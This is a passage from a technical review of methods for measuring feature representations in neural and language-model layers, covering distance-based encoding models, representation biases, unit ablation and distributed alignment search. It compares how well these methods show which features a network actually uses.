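The decoding step can also use noise that units share. In the earlier pair of units, A responded to a feature and B contained only the noise that obscured it. Back-to-back regression gave the feature a score of 0.20 from A alone and 0.93 from both units. Adding B made the Euclidean distance model perform worse.

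However, the score measures how cleanly a feature can be recovered, not how far it moves the activation vector. In the toy layer, number and tense would both score 1, although tense has more than 400 times the importance of number in the distance model. Researchers need the recovery score to find out which features are present, and the distance model's importance score to find out which ones organise the layer.

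In simulations with correlated factors and correlated observations, King and colleagues found that back-to-back regression identified the true causes better than least-squares regression and two methods that look for shared components. They then applied it to magnetic recordings of brain activity from 102 people reading. Although longer words tend to be rarer, it separated the early effect of length from the later effect of frequency better than standard techniques did. The 2024 BERT study mentions back-to-back regression as another multivariate approach but doesn't compare it with the MLEM.

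### Simulations with a known answer

A network's true importances are unknown, so researchers test importance measures on data they have generated. One benchmark in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) has two inputs, and the response is the square of the first input plus noise. The correlation between the inputs is set at 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and a good measure should give the second input no importance at any of these correlations.

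*Metric Learning Encoding Models*, the November 2025 rewrite of the BERT study, reports two sets of simulations in its abstract. On synthetic data, Jalouzot and colleagues found that MLEMs recovered the true importances better than existing methods such as feature-reweighted RSA, the regression on distances that allows negative weights. On real language data, the importances MLEMs gave to features such as gender and tense were more robust to noise. The abstract gives no effect sizes or design details, and feature-reweighted RSA is the only existing method it names.

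The first result is useful, but the claim it supports depends on how the synthetic data were made. If the true distances included interactions, a model with weights only for single features would do worse because it lacked interaction terms. If the true weights were all positive and the data were noisy, the MLEM's constraint would help by ruling out impossible solutions.

Comparing MLEMs with per-unit regression would help most in choosing between joint and separate models. When features are crossed and their effects are additive, a feature's squared coefficients, summed over units, equal its weight in a least-squares distance model. Simulations under these conditions should therefore show little difference between the two approaches, apart from estimation error. The abstract presents MLEMs as an improvement on univariate methods, but it doesn't mention per-unit regression as a comparison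 method in either set of simulations.

Two other simulation studies suggest that a better fit may not mean a more accurate account. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated responses from one set of features and tested whether regression or RSA could distinguish it from a rival set with some features replaced. The standard condition had 200 stimuli and 20 features, five of them replaced, and they ran every condition 1,000 times. Regression beat one common form of RSA when the responses were a weighted sum of the features. That form of RSA beat regression when the responses came from passing distances between stimuli through an S-shaped function, but RSA with Euclidean distances didn't.

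Gao and colleagues also simulated brain scans and learned weights from the features to each voxel before comparing distances. The learned weights improved the held-out fit of both the true and rival features, but didn't consistently make it easier to tell which set was true.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three images was the odd one out. They then used each fitted network in turn to simulate judgements and refitted all 20 to those judgements. Even with millions of simulated judgements, the network that had generated the data ranked first less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

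Their fitting procedure, like an MLEM's, learns a matrix that stretches and mixes the inputs until the similarities match. That matrix has an entry for every pair of a network's units, whereas an MLEM with 12 features has only 78 entries. The danger is therefore smaller for an MLEM, though it grows as researchers add features and interactions.

### The study of 43 language models

The 2026 comparison by Jalouzot and colleagues is the largest application of MLEMs so far. It covers 10 families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 14 billion parameters. Seven families are transformers (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, OLMo-2, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Qwen3). Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text, and RWKV-7 is a recurrent network.

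The researchers gave every model the same 7,700 or so artificial sentences and fitted a separate MLEM to each layer of each model. The 12 features are the type and position of the relative clause; the number, gender and frequency of each of three nouns; and the choice of verb, "see" or "like".

The held-out correlation was about 0.2 in early and late layers and 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers. It peaked at a similar relative depth in models of the same family, whatever their size, but that depth differed between families. The type and position of the relative clause were also usually most important in the middle layers.

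To compare whole models, Jalouzot and colleagues gave each model a profile consisting of the importances of the 12 features at each layer. Since models differ in depth, they aligned the profiles with dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to match another, and measured the distance that remained. They then fitted a second MLEM to these distances, using properties of the models as features. Release date had the highest importance, followed by model family. Parameter count, the amount of training text and depth contributed less, and architecture and the ratio of depth to width contributed little.

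They also looked for individual layers with similar profiles in different model families. The choice of verb was moderately important in layer 8 of Pythia-1.4B and layer 14 of Mamba2-780M, but much more important in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. Plots of the activations showed the same difference, with sentences forming sharper clusters by verb in the Qwen layer.

### What release date and family can stand for

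The ranking of model properties is less reliable than the importances of the linguistic features, because the properties overlap. Jalouzot and colleagues left out width and vocabulary size because they were too strongly correlated with the other properties, and describe the remaining correlations as moderate. Plain shuffling can still pair GPT-2 with a release date in 2025. Models in the same family have similar release dates, so a conditional shuffle within families would hardly change the dates.

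The 43 models form 903 pairs, but the models in each family appeared within about a year of one another. The evidence on release date therefore comes from roughly ten separate points. Architecture is also constant within each family, and the only recurrent networks are from RWKV-7, so the effect of their architecture can't be separated from the effects of everything else about that family.

Training data could also explain some of the similarities. The closest matches the study illustrates are Pythia with Mamba and Pythia with Mamba-2. These models differ in architecture but were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Qwen3, the poor match in both examples, was trained on a different and far larger collection. Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledge that release date stands in for many things that changed together, including the type of training data.

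The choice of models may also have favoured family over size. The researchers excluded the Pythia models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters because the fits stayed near the floor and didn't reliably pick up the two properties of the relative clause, and concluded that these models were too small. But they kept GPT-2, OPT and Mamba models with 117 to 130 million parameters, so size can't be the whole reason. They also dropped Pythia-2.8B because its importances were degenerate and inconsistent with those of neighbouring Pythia models, and they suspect a faulty file or failed training. They may well be right, but removing a model partly because it differs from others in its family makes the family look more uniform.

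### Weak fits and missing features

A rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 means that the predicted order accounts for 25% to 49% of the variance in the actual order of the distances. At 0.2, it accounts for 4%. The identity of the nouns may explain some of the rest. The model uses their gender, number and frequency, but it treats two different nouns with frequency scores of 5.35 and 5.38 as almost the same in frequency.

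Weak fits also distort comparisons between layers, because a feature can't remove much more correlation than the model had to begin with. Suppose two features have importances of 0.4 and 0.2 in one layer. A second layer with importances of 0.2 and 0.1 has the same proportions but a weaker fit, and its Euclidean distance from the first is 0.22. A third layer with importances of 0.2 and 0.4 has the opposite ranking, but its distance from the first is only slightly larger, at 0.28.

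Differences in fit could account for one of the study's more striking patterns. In a plot of the profiles, many families trace a loop, with the last layers returning close to the first. The fit is poor at both ends of the network, so all the importances there are small, and the profiles would be similar for that reason alone. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest instead that the last layers return because they have to turn the internal representation back into words. The loop was much less clear when the researchers compared the raw distances without using features. Dividing each layer's importances by its overall fit would help decide between the explanations, though it would magnify the errors in the layers that fit worst.

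The profiles also depend on which sentences are used. A feature that holds for half the sentences differs in about 50% of pairs, whereas one that holds for 2% of them differs in about 4%. If both had the same weight and the score were squared error, the rare feature would be less than a sixth as important. Half the sentences in this collection have a relative clause in the middle, which is much less common in ordinary prose, so the same network could have a different profile on natural text. Jalouzot and colleagues list natural text as a next step.

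Their failed attempt to join the activations of all the words suggests that the results also depend on which position in the sentence is examined. The published profiles describe the layer's activity at the full stop, not in general.

The study fits no models to single units. Ordinary regressions for each unit would show whether the verb's high importance in Qwen3-4B comes from small shifts in hundreds of units or from one unit with an extreme range. The BERT study also lacks these regressions.

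## Does a high importance score mean that the network uses the feature?

A high importance score means that a feature moves a layer's activation vectors a long way, which doesn't guarantee that later layers use it. A network can also rely on a feature that barely moves its activations. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes, though these experiments can miss things too.

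### Distance as a sign of use

In their study of BERT, Jalouzot and colleagues argue that a high importance score suggests that the network uses the feature. Later layers compute from the activation vector, so sentences with nearly the same vector should affect them similarly, while sentences with distant vectors can affect them very differently. A feature that separates sentences widely would therefore probably matter at that stage of processing.

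Jalouzot and colleagues support this with a comparison to probes. A linear probe decoded each of the top four features almost perfectly from every layer of BERT, so probe accuracy couldn't show where in the network a feature mattered. The importance scores differed between layers, but stayed roughly constant in an untrained BERT. They infer from these differences that BERT begins computations involving tense at layer 5 and subject person at layer 7.

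The comparison shows that importances measure something that probe accuracy doesn't, but that may not be how much the network uses a feature. How much a change in activation affects the next layer also depends on that layer's weights. In the toy layer, changing the tense moves unit 2 by 3, and changing the number moves unit 3 by 0.2. If the next layer multiplies unit 2 by 1 and unit 3 by 15, both changes have an effect of 3. If its weights on units 1 and 2 are zero, tense has no effect, even though it contributes most to the distances. Distance would be a fair guide to a feature's effect on average if the next layer's weights were random, but training sets them.

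### An easy feature and a hard one

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested the link between representation and use in networks trained on controlled tasks. One small network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned to compute both perfectly on held-out data, so both features were equally important to its behaviour.

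However, in a follow-up essay, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations of the layer just before the outputs, while the hard feature explained only about 5%.

These percentages come from regressing each unit on the feature and adding up the explained variance. A tenfold difference means the easy feature moves the activation vector about 3.2 times as far. A distance model would give it about ten times the weight and, if the score were R², about 100 times the importance. Neither the regression nor the distance model would suggest that the network depends on both features equally.

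To check that the network used the hard feature's small share of the variance, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of this difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. A large enough change flipped the network's output for the hard feature on every example without changing its outputs for the easy feature. Changing the activations along the easy feature's direction had the corresponding effect, but the change had to be larger.

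### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

Learning order is part of the explanation. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and features that it learns first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. In the original training run, the easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. A rise in a feature's importance during training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is still learning it.

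The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, the XOR of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Network P has one unit for OR and one for AND, and subtracts AND from OR. Network Q has one unit that detects when only the first input is 1 and another that detects when only the second is 1, and adds their outputs.

| Inputs | XOR | P: OR | P: AND | Q: first only | Q: second only |
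|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute XOR exactly, yet XOR explains only a third of the variance in each unit. The rest comes from distinctions that the output doesn't depend on. P separates (0, 0) from (1, 1), and Q separates (0, 1) from (1, 0).

Comparing distances works even worse here. Over the six pairs of inputs, the squared distances in P and Q have a correlation of −1, so classical RSA would give the lowest possible similarity score to two networks that compute the same function. Within either network, the average squared distance is 1 both for pairs that differ in XOR and for pairs that agree, so a distance model with XOR as its only feature would have no correlation with the network's distances.

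Lampinen and colleagues allowed for such alternatives by giving the regression a separate predictor for each of the 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs. This change alone left a large gap between the easy and hard features. The gap disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, when they also trained the network on the hard feature first. Using separate predictors requires knowing which inputs the feature is computed from and listing every pattern, which is rarely possible for a real language model.

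Per-unit regressions and distance models can both mislead because they are fitted to activations, without any information about the output. Looking at single units doesn't help much. Lampinen and colleagues found that even units with information about the hard feature tended to have more of their variance explained by the easy one. They warn that an analyst might group such units with those that carry only the easy feature, or discard them for responding to both. The clustering of BERT's units by main feature could lead to the first mistake.

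The number of possible answers also affected how much variance a feature explained. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because a rare yes-or-no feature has less variance itself.

The bias doesn't always favour the easier feature. Some image-recognition networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Analysts therefore have no standard correction to apply to importance scores.

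### What the scores can still show

An analysis that finds the easy feature has found something true, because that feature does affect the network's behaviour. In one comparison, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and the two do share that computation. But the analysis may miss other features that matter just as much, which makes it hard to claim that it is complete. Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude from this that researchers should stop analysing representations.

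Representation strength can also affect what a network learns next. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activations, with both features predicting the answer equally well. As the features became more predictive, the classifiers came to rely more on the easy one. So a high importance score may indicate which features a network will learn to use in later training, even if it is a poor measure of what the network uses now.

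The small networks are an unusually clean case because each feature had its own output. Language models are trained to predict words, not to report features such as whether a relative clause comes in the middle of a sentence. The results show that a feature's importance score and the network's use of it can differ greatly, but they don't show how often this happens in language models.

Importance can also be very low when a localised mechanism computes the feature, the case that Jalouzot and colleagues warn about. Suppose a layer has 768 independent units of equal variance, where one encodes tense perfectly and the other 767 encode unlabelled, normally distributed content. Tense then accounts for 0.13% of the variance in activations and about 0.07% of the variance in squared distances, but the next layer could still decode tense from that unit without error.

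### Layers with structure but little effect

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found similar mismatches in language models. At layer 5, RSA showed only a modest match with the predicted distances, but changing the activations along the magnitude direction shifted the probability of the model's answer in a comparison task by 0.028, compared with 0.007 for random directions. Late layers had a clear geometric structure, yet changing their activations had no real effect on the comparisons. That structure may still serve another purpose, such as predicting later words, so the result shows a lack of use only for the task tested.

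Decodable information can also have little effect on a model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a concept's parent category can be recovered from activations and whether the same directions control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models did fairly well on both tests, while Qwen3 14B often did reasonably well on recovery but poorly on control. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction in Gemma encoded whether earlier gains and losses had been realised, and it generalised to new prompts, but pushing activations along it didn't reliably change the model's choices about risk.

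A failed push is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might use the information in a different form or at another layer, or have copies of it that the push did not change. Still, these results are a good reason not to infer use from decoding or geometry alone.

### Removing the units that respond most

The most direct test of per-unit scores is to rank units by how strongly they respond to a feature, switch off the top ones and measure how much the network's performance drops. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair.

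They recorded every unit in the vectors passed between layers, at the last word or word fragment of each sentence. For each unit, they tested whether the absolute value of its activation differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They selected the top 1% of units, about 870 in the Gemma model. Selections made from separate halves of the sentences overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, whereas random selections would overlap by about 1%.

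They then set the selected units to zero and tested the model on sentences they hadn't used to select the units. The model's accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for an equal number of random units. Setting the selected units to their average values instead of zero also reduced accuracy more than removing random units.

The models varied widely around this average. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by 0.8 in DeepSeek. The other four models lost between 3.9 and 5.5 points. Effects were not significantly larger for phenomena with more consistent unit selections. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a grammatical contrast without the model depending on it much.

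Some units were selected for more than one kind of agreement. The units selected for subject–verb, determiner–noun and anaphor agreement (as in "the girl saw herself") overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for other phenomena. This overlap is evidence about which units respond to agreement, but the researchers didn't test whether the network uses the shared units in particular for several kinds of agreement.

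Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the top units may overlook distributed representations. Their test also misses some localised representations. It cannot select a unit that switches from −1 to +1 between conditions, even if the model's judgement depends entirely on that unit, because the activation has the same size in both conditions.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that structural properties of languages became easier to decode in deeper layers, but its interventions didn't find a small set of neurons whose manipulation selectively disrupted those properties. The neurons that mattered most for generating text were the ones that stayed stable when the script or word order changed.

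### Swapping directions instead of units

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for directions in activation space that affect the output in a predicted way. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes on its way to the answer, and then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on a base input and on a second input with a different value of the variable.
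2. Replace part of the base activation vector with the corresponding part from the second input.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether it gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.
4. Adjust the directions that define the replaced part until this happens as often as possible.

If the vectors are y₁ for the base input and y₂ for the second, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new vector is

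y₁ + RRᵀ(y₂ − y₁)

Choosing the axes of particular units as columns swaps just those units. Choosing all the axes swaps the whole vector.

Because DAS is fitted to the output, it doesn't favour high-variance features. In the toy layer, the additive approximation gives a tense direction of (2.8, 3.0, 0). If the next layer reads tense only from unit 2, the best direction for a swap is (0, 1, 0), which doesn't change unit 1.

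The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of swap on the same tasks. One task is a multiple-choice question where the variable is the position of the right answer. Another uses questions about cities, and the swap should change the country without changing the continent or language. In an addition task, the variable is the carried digit. Replacing the carried 1 in 17 + 25 with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

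The table shows how often the swap gave the predicted answer in Llama 3.1 8B, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer position | Country | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected units | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
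| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

Learned directions did best in every column, and single units usually did better than SAE features and principal components. Mueller and colleagues conclude that units can be useful to analyze, but that directions not aligned with them are generally better. The weak results for SAE features fit Arora and colleagues' observation that supervised methods often outperform them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also points out that SAE features aren't a unique way to decompose a model's activity.

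Learned directions do better partly because a set of units is a special case of a set of directions, which gives DAS more freedom to fit the training examples. The units in this benchmark also come mostly from the vectors passed between layers, where the native axes have only a small advantage over random ones. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about neurons inside MLP blocks, where Arora and colleagues found compact circuits.

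Some scores are also less impressive than they look. In half the tests for the country variable, the question concerns another attribute and the answer should stay the same. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, so the 58% for learned directions is a modest success and the 53% for units is a very small one. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, all methods were close to chance on the carried digit.

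*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from the same benchmark. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS, which raised the average in Llama from 58% to 70% for the country variable and from 75% to 84% for the continent. Results for the carried digit didn't improve. Arad and colleagues caution that flexible nonlinear methods can find features that aren't in the model, which is also why powerful probes are hard to interpret. A simpler version with a single nonlinear function did about as well as the more flexible one, which slightly eases this concern.

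Linear swaps can mislead too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023. Suppose unit 1 changes by 2 with tense but doesn't affect the next layer. Unit 2 never changes, but would affect the next layer if it did. Swapping along the diagonal between them adds 1 to both units, and the change in unit 2 alters the output. The model therefore appears to use tense, although these units normally pass no information about tense to the output. Swapping each unit separately would expose the mistake, because neither swap changes the output.

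### How researchers choose what to change

An intervention can test only the units or directions that someone has selected. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually select them with regression, principal components or clustering, all of which favour features that explain a lot of variance. In their small network, an analyst who intervened on only the top two principal components would correctly confirm that the network uses the easy feature. The analyst would not test the hard feature, because the network's output for it was no better than chance when the researchers kept fewer than four components.

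A strong intervention can also hide the contributions of other features if it pushes one feature far enough to determine the output by itself. The researcher may then conclude that this feature is the only cause when it is one of several. To guard against this, Arora and colleagues use a completeness score, which tests what the model can still do without the selected units.

Ranking components by their measured effects avoids the bias towards high variance, but the effects of removing components one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Mueller and colleagues note this possibility in their tests on connections between parts of a model, which use a score where 0 means that the selected connections reproduce the full model's behaviour. On a task about who receives an object in a sentence, selecting connections by their exact individual effects scored 0.02 in GPT-2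 but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where a faster approximation scored 0.01. The exact method's poor result in Qwen may also be due to its using fewer examples, because it is slow.

DAS avoids ranking units, but it needs a hypothesis about what the model computes. The low scores for the carried digit could mean that Llama doesn't add numbers by carrying, or that it stores the carry in a form that no set of directions captures. Mueller and colleagues leave both possibilities open.
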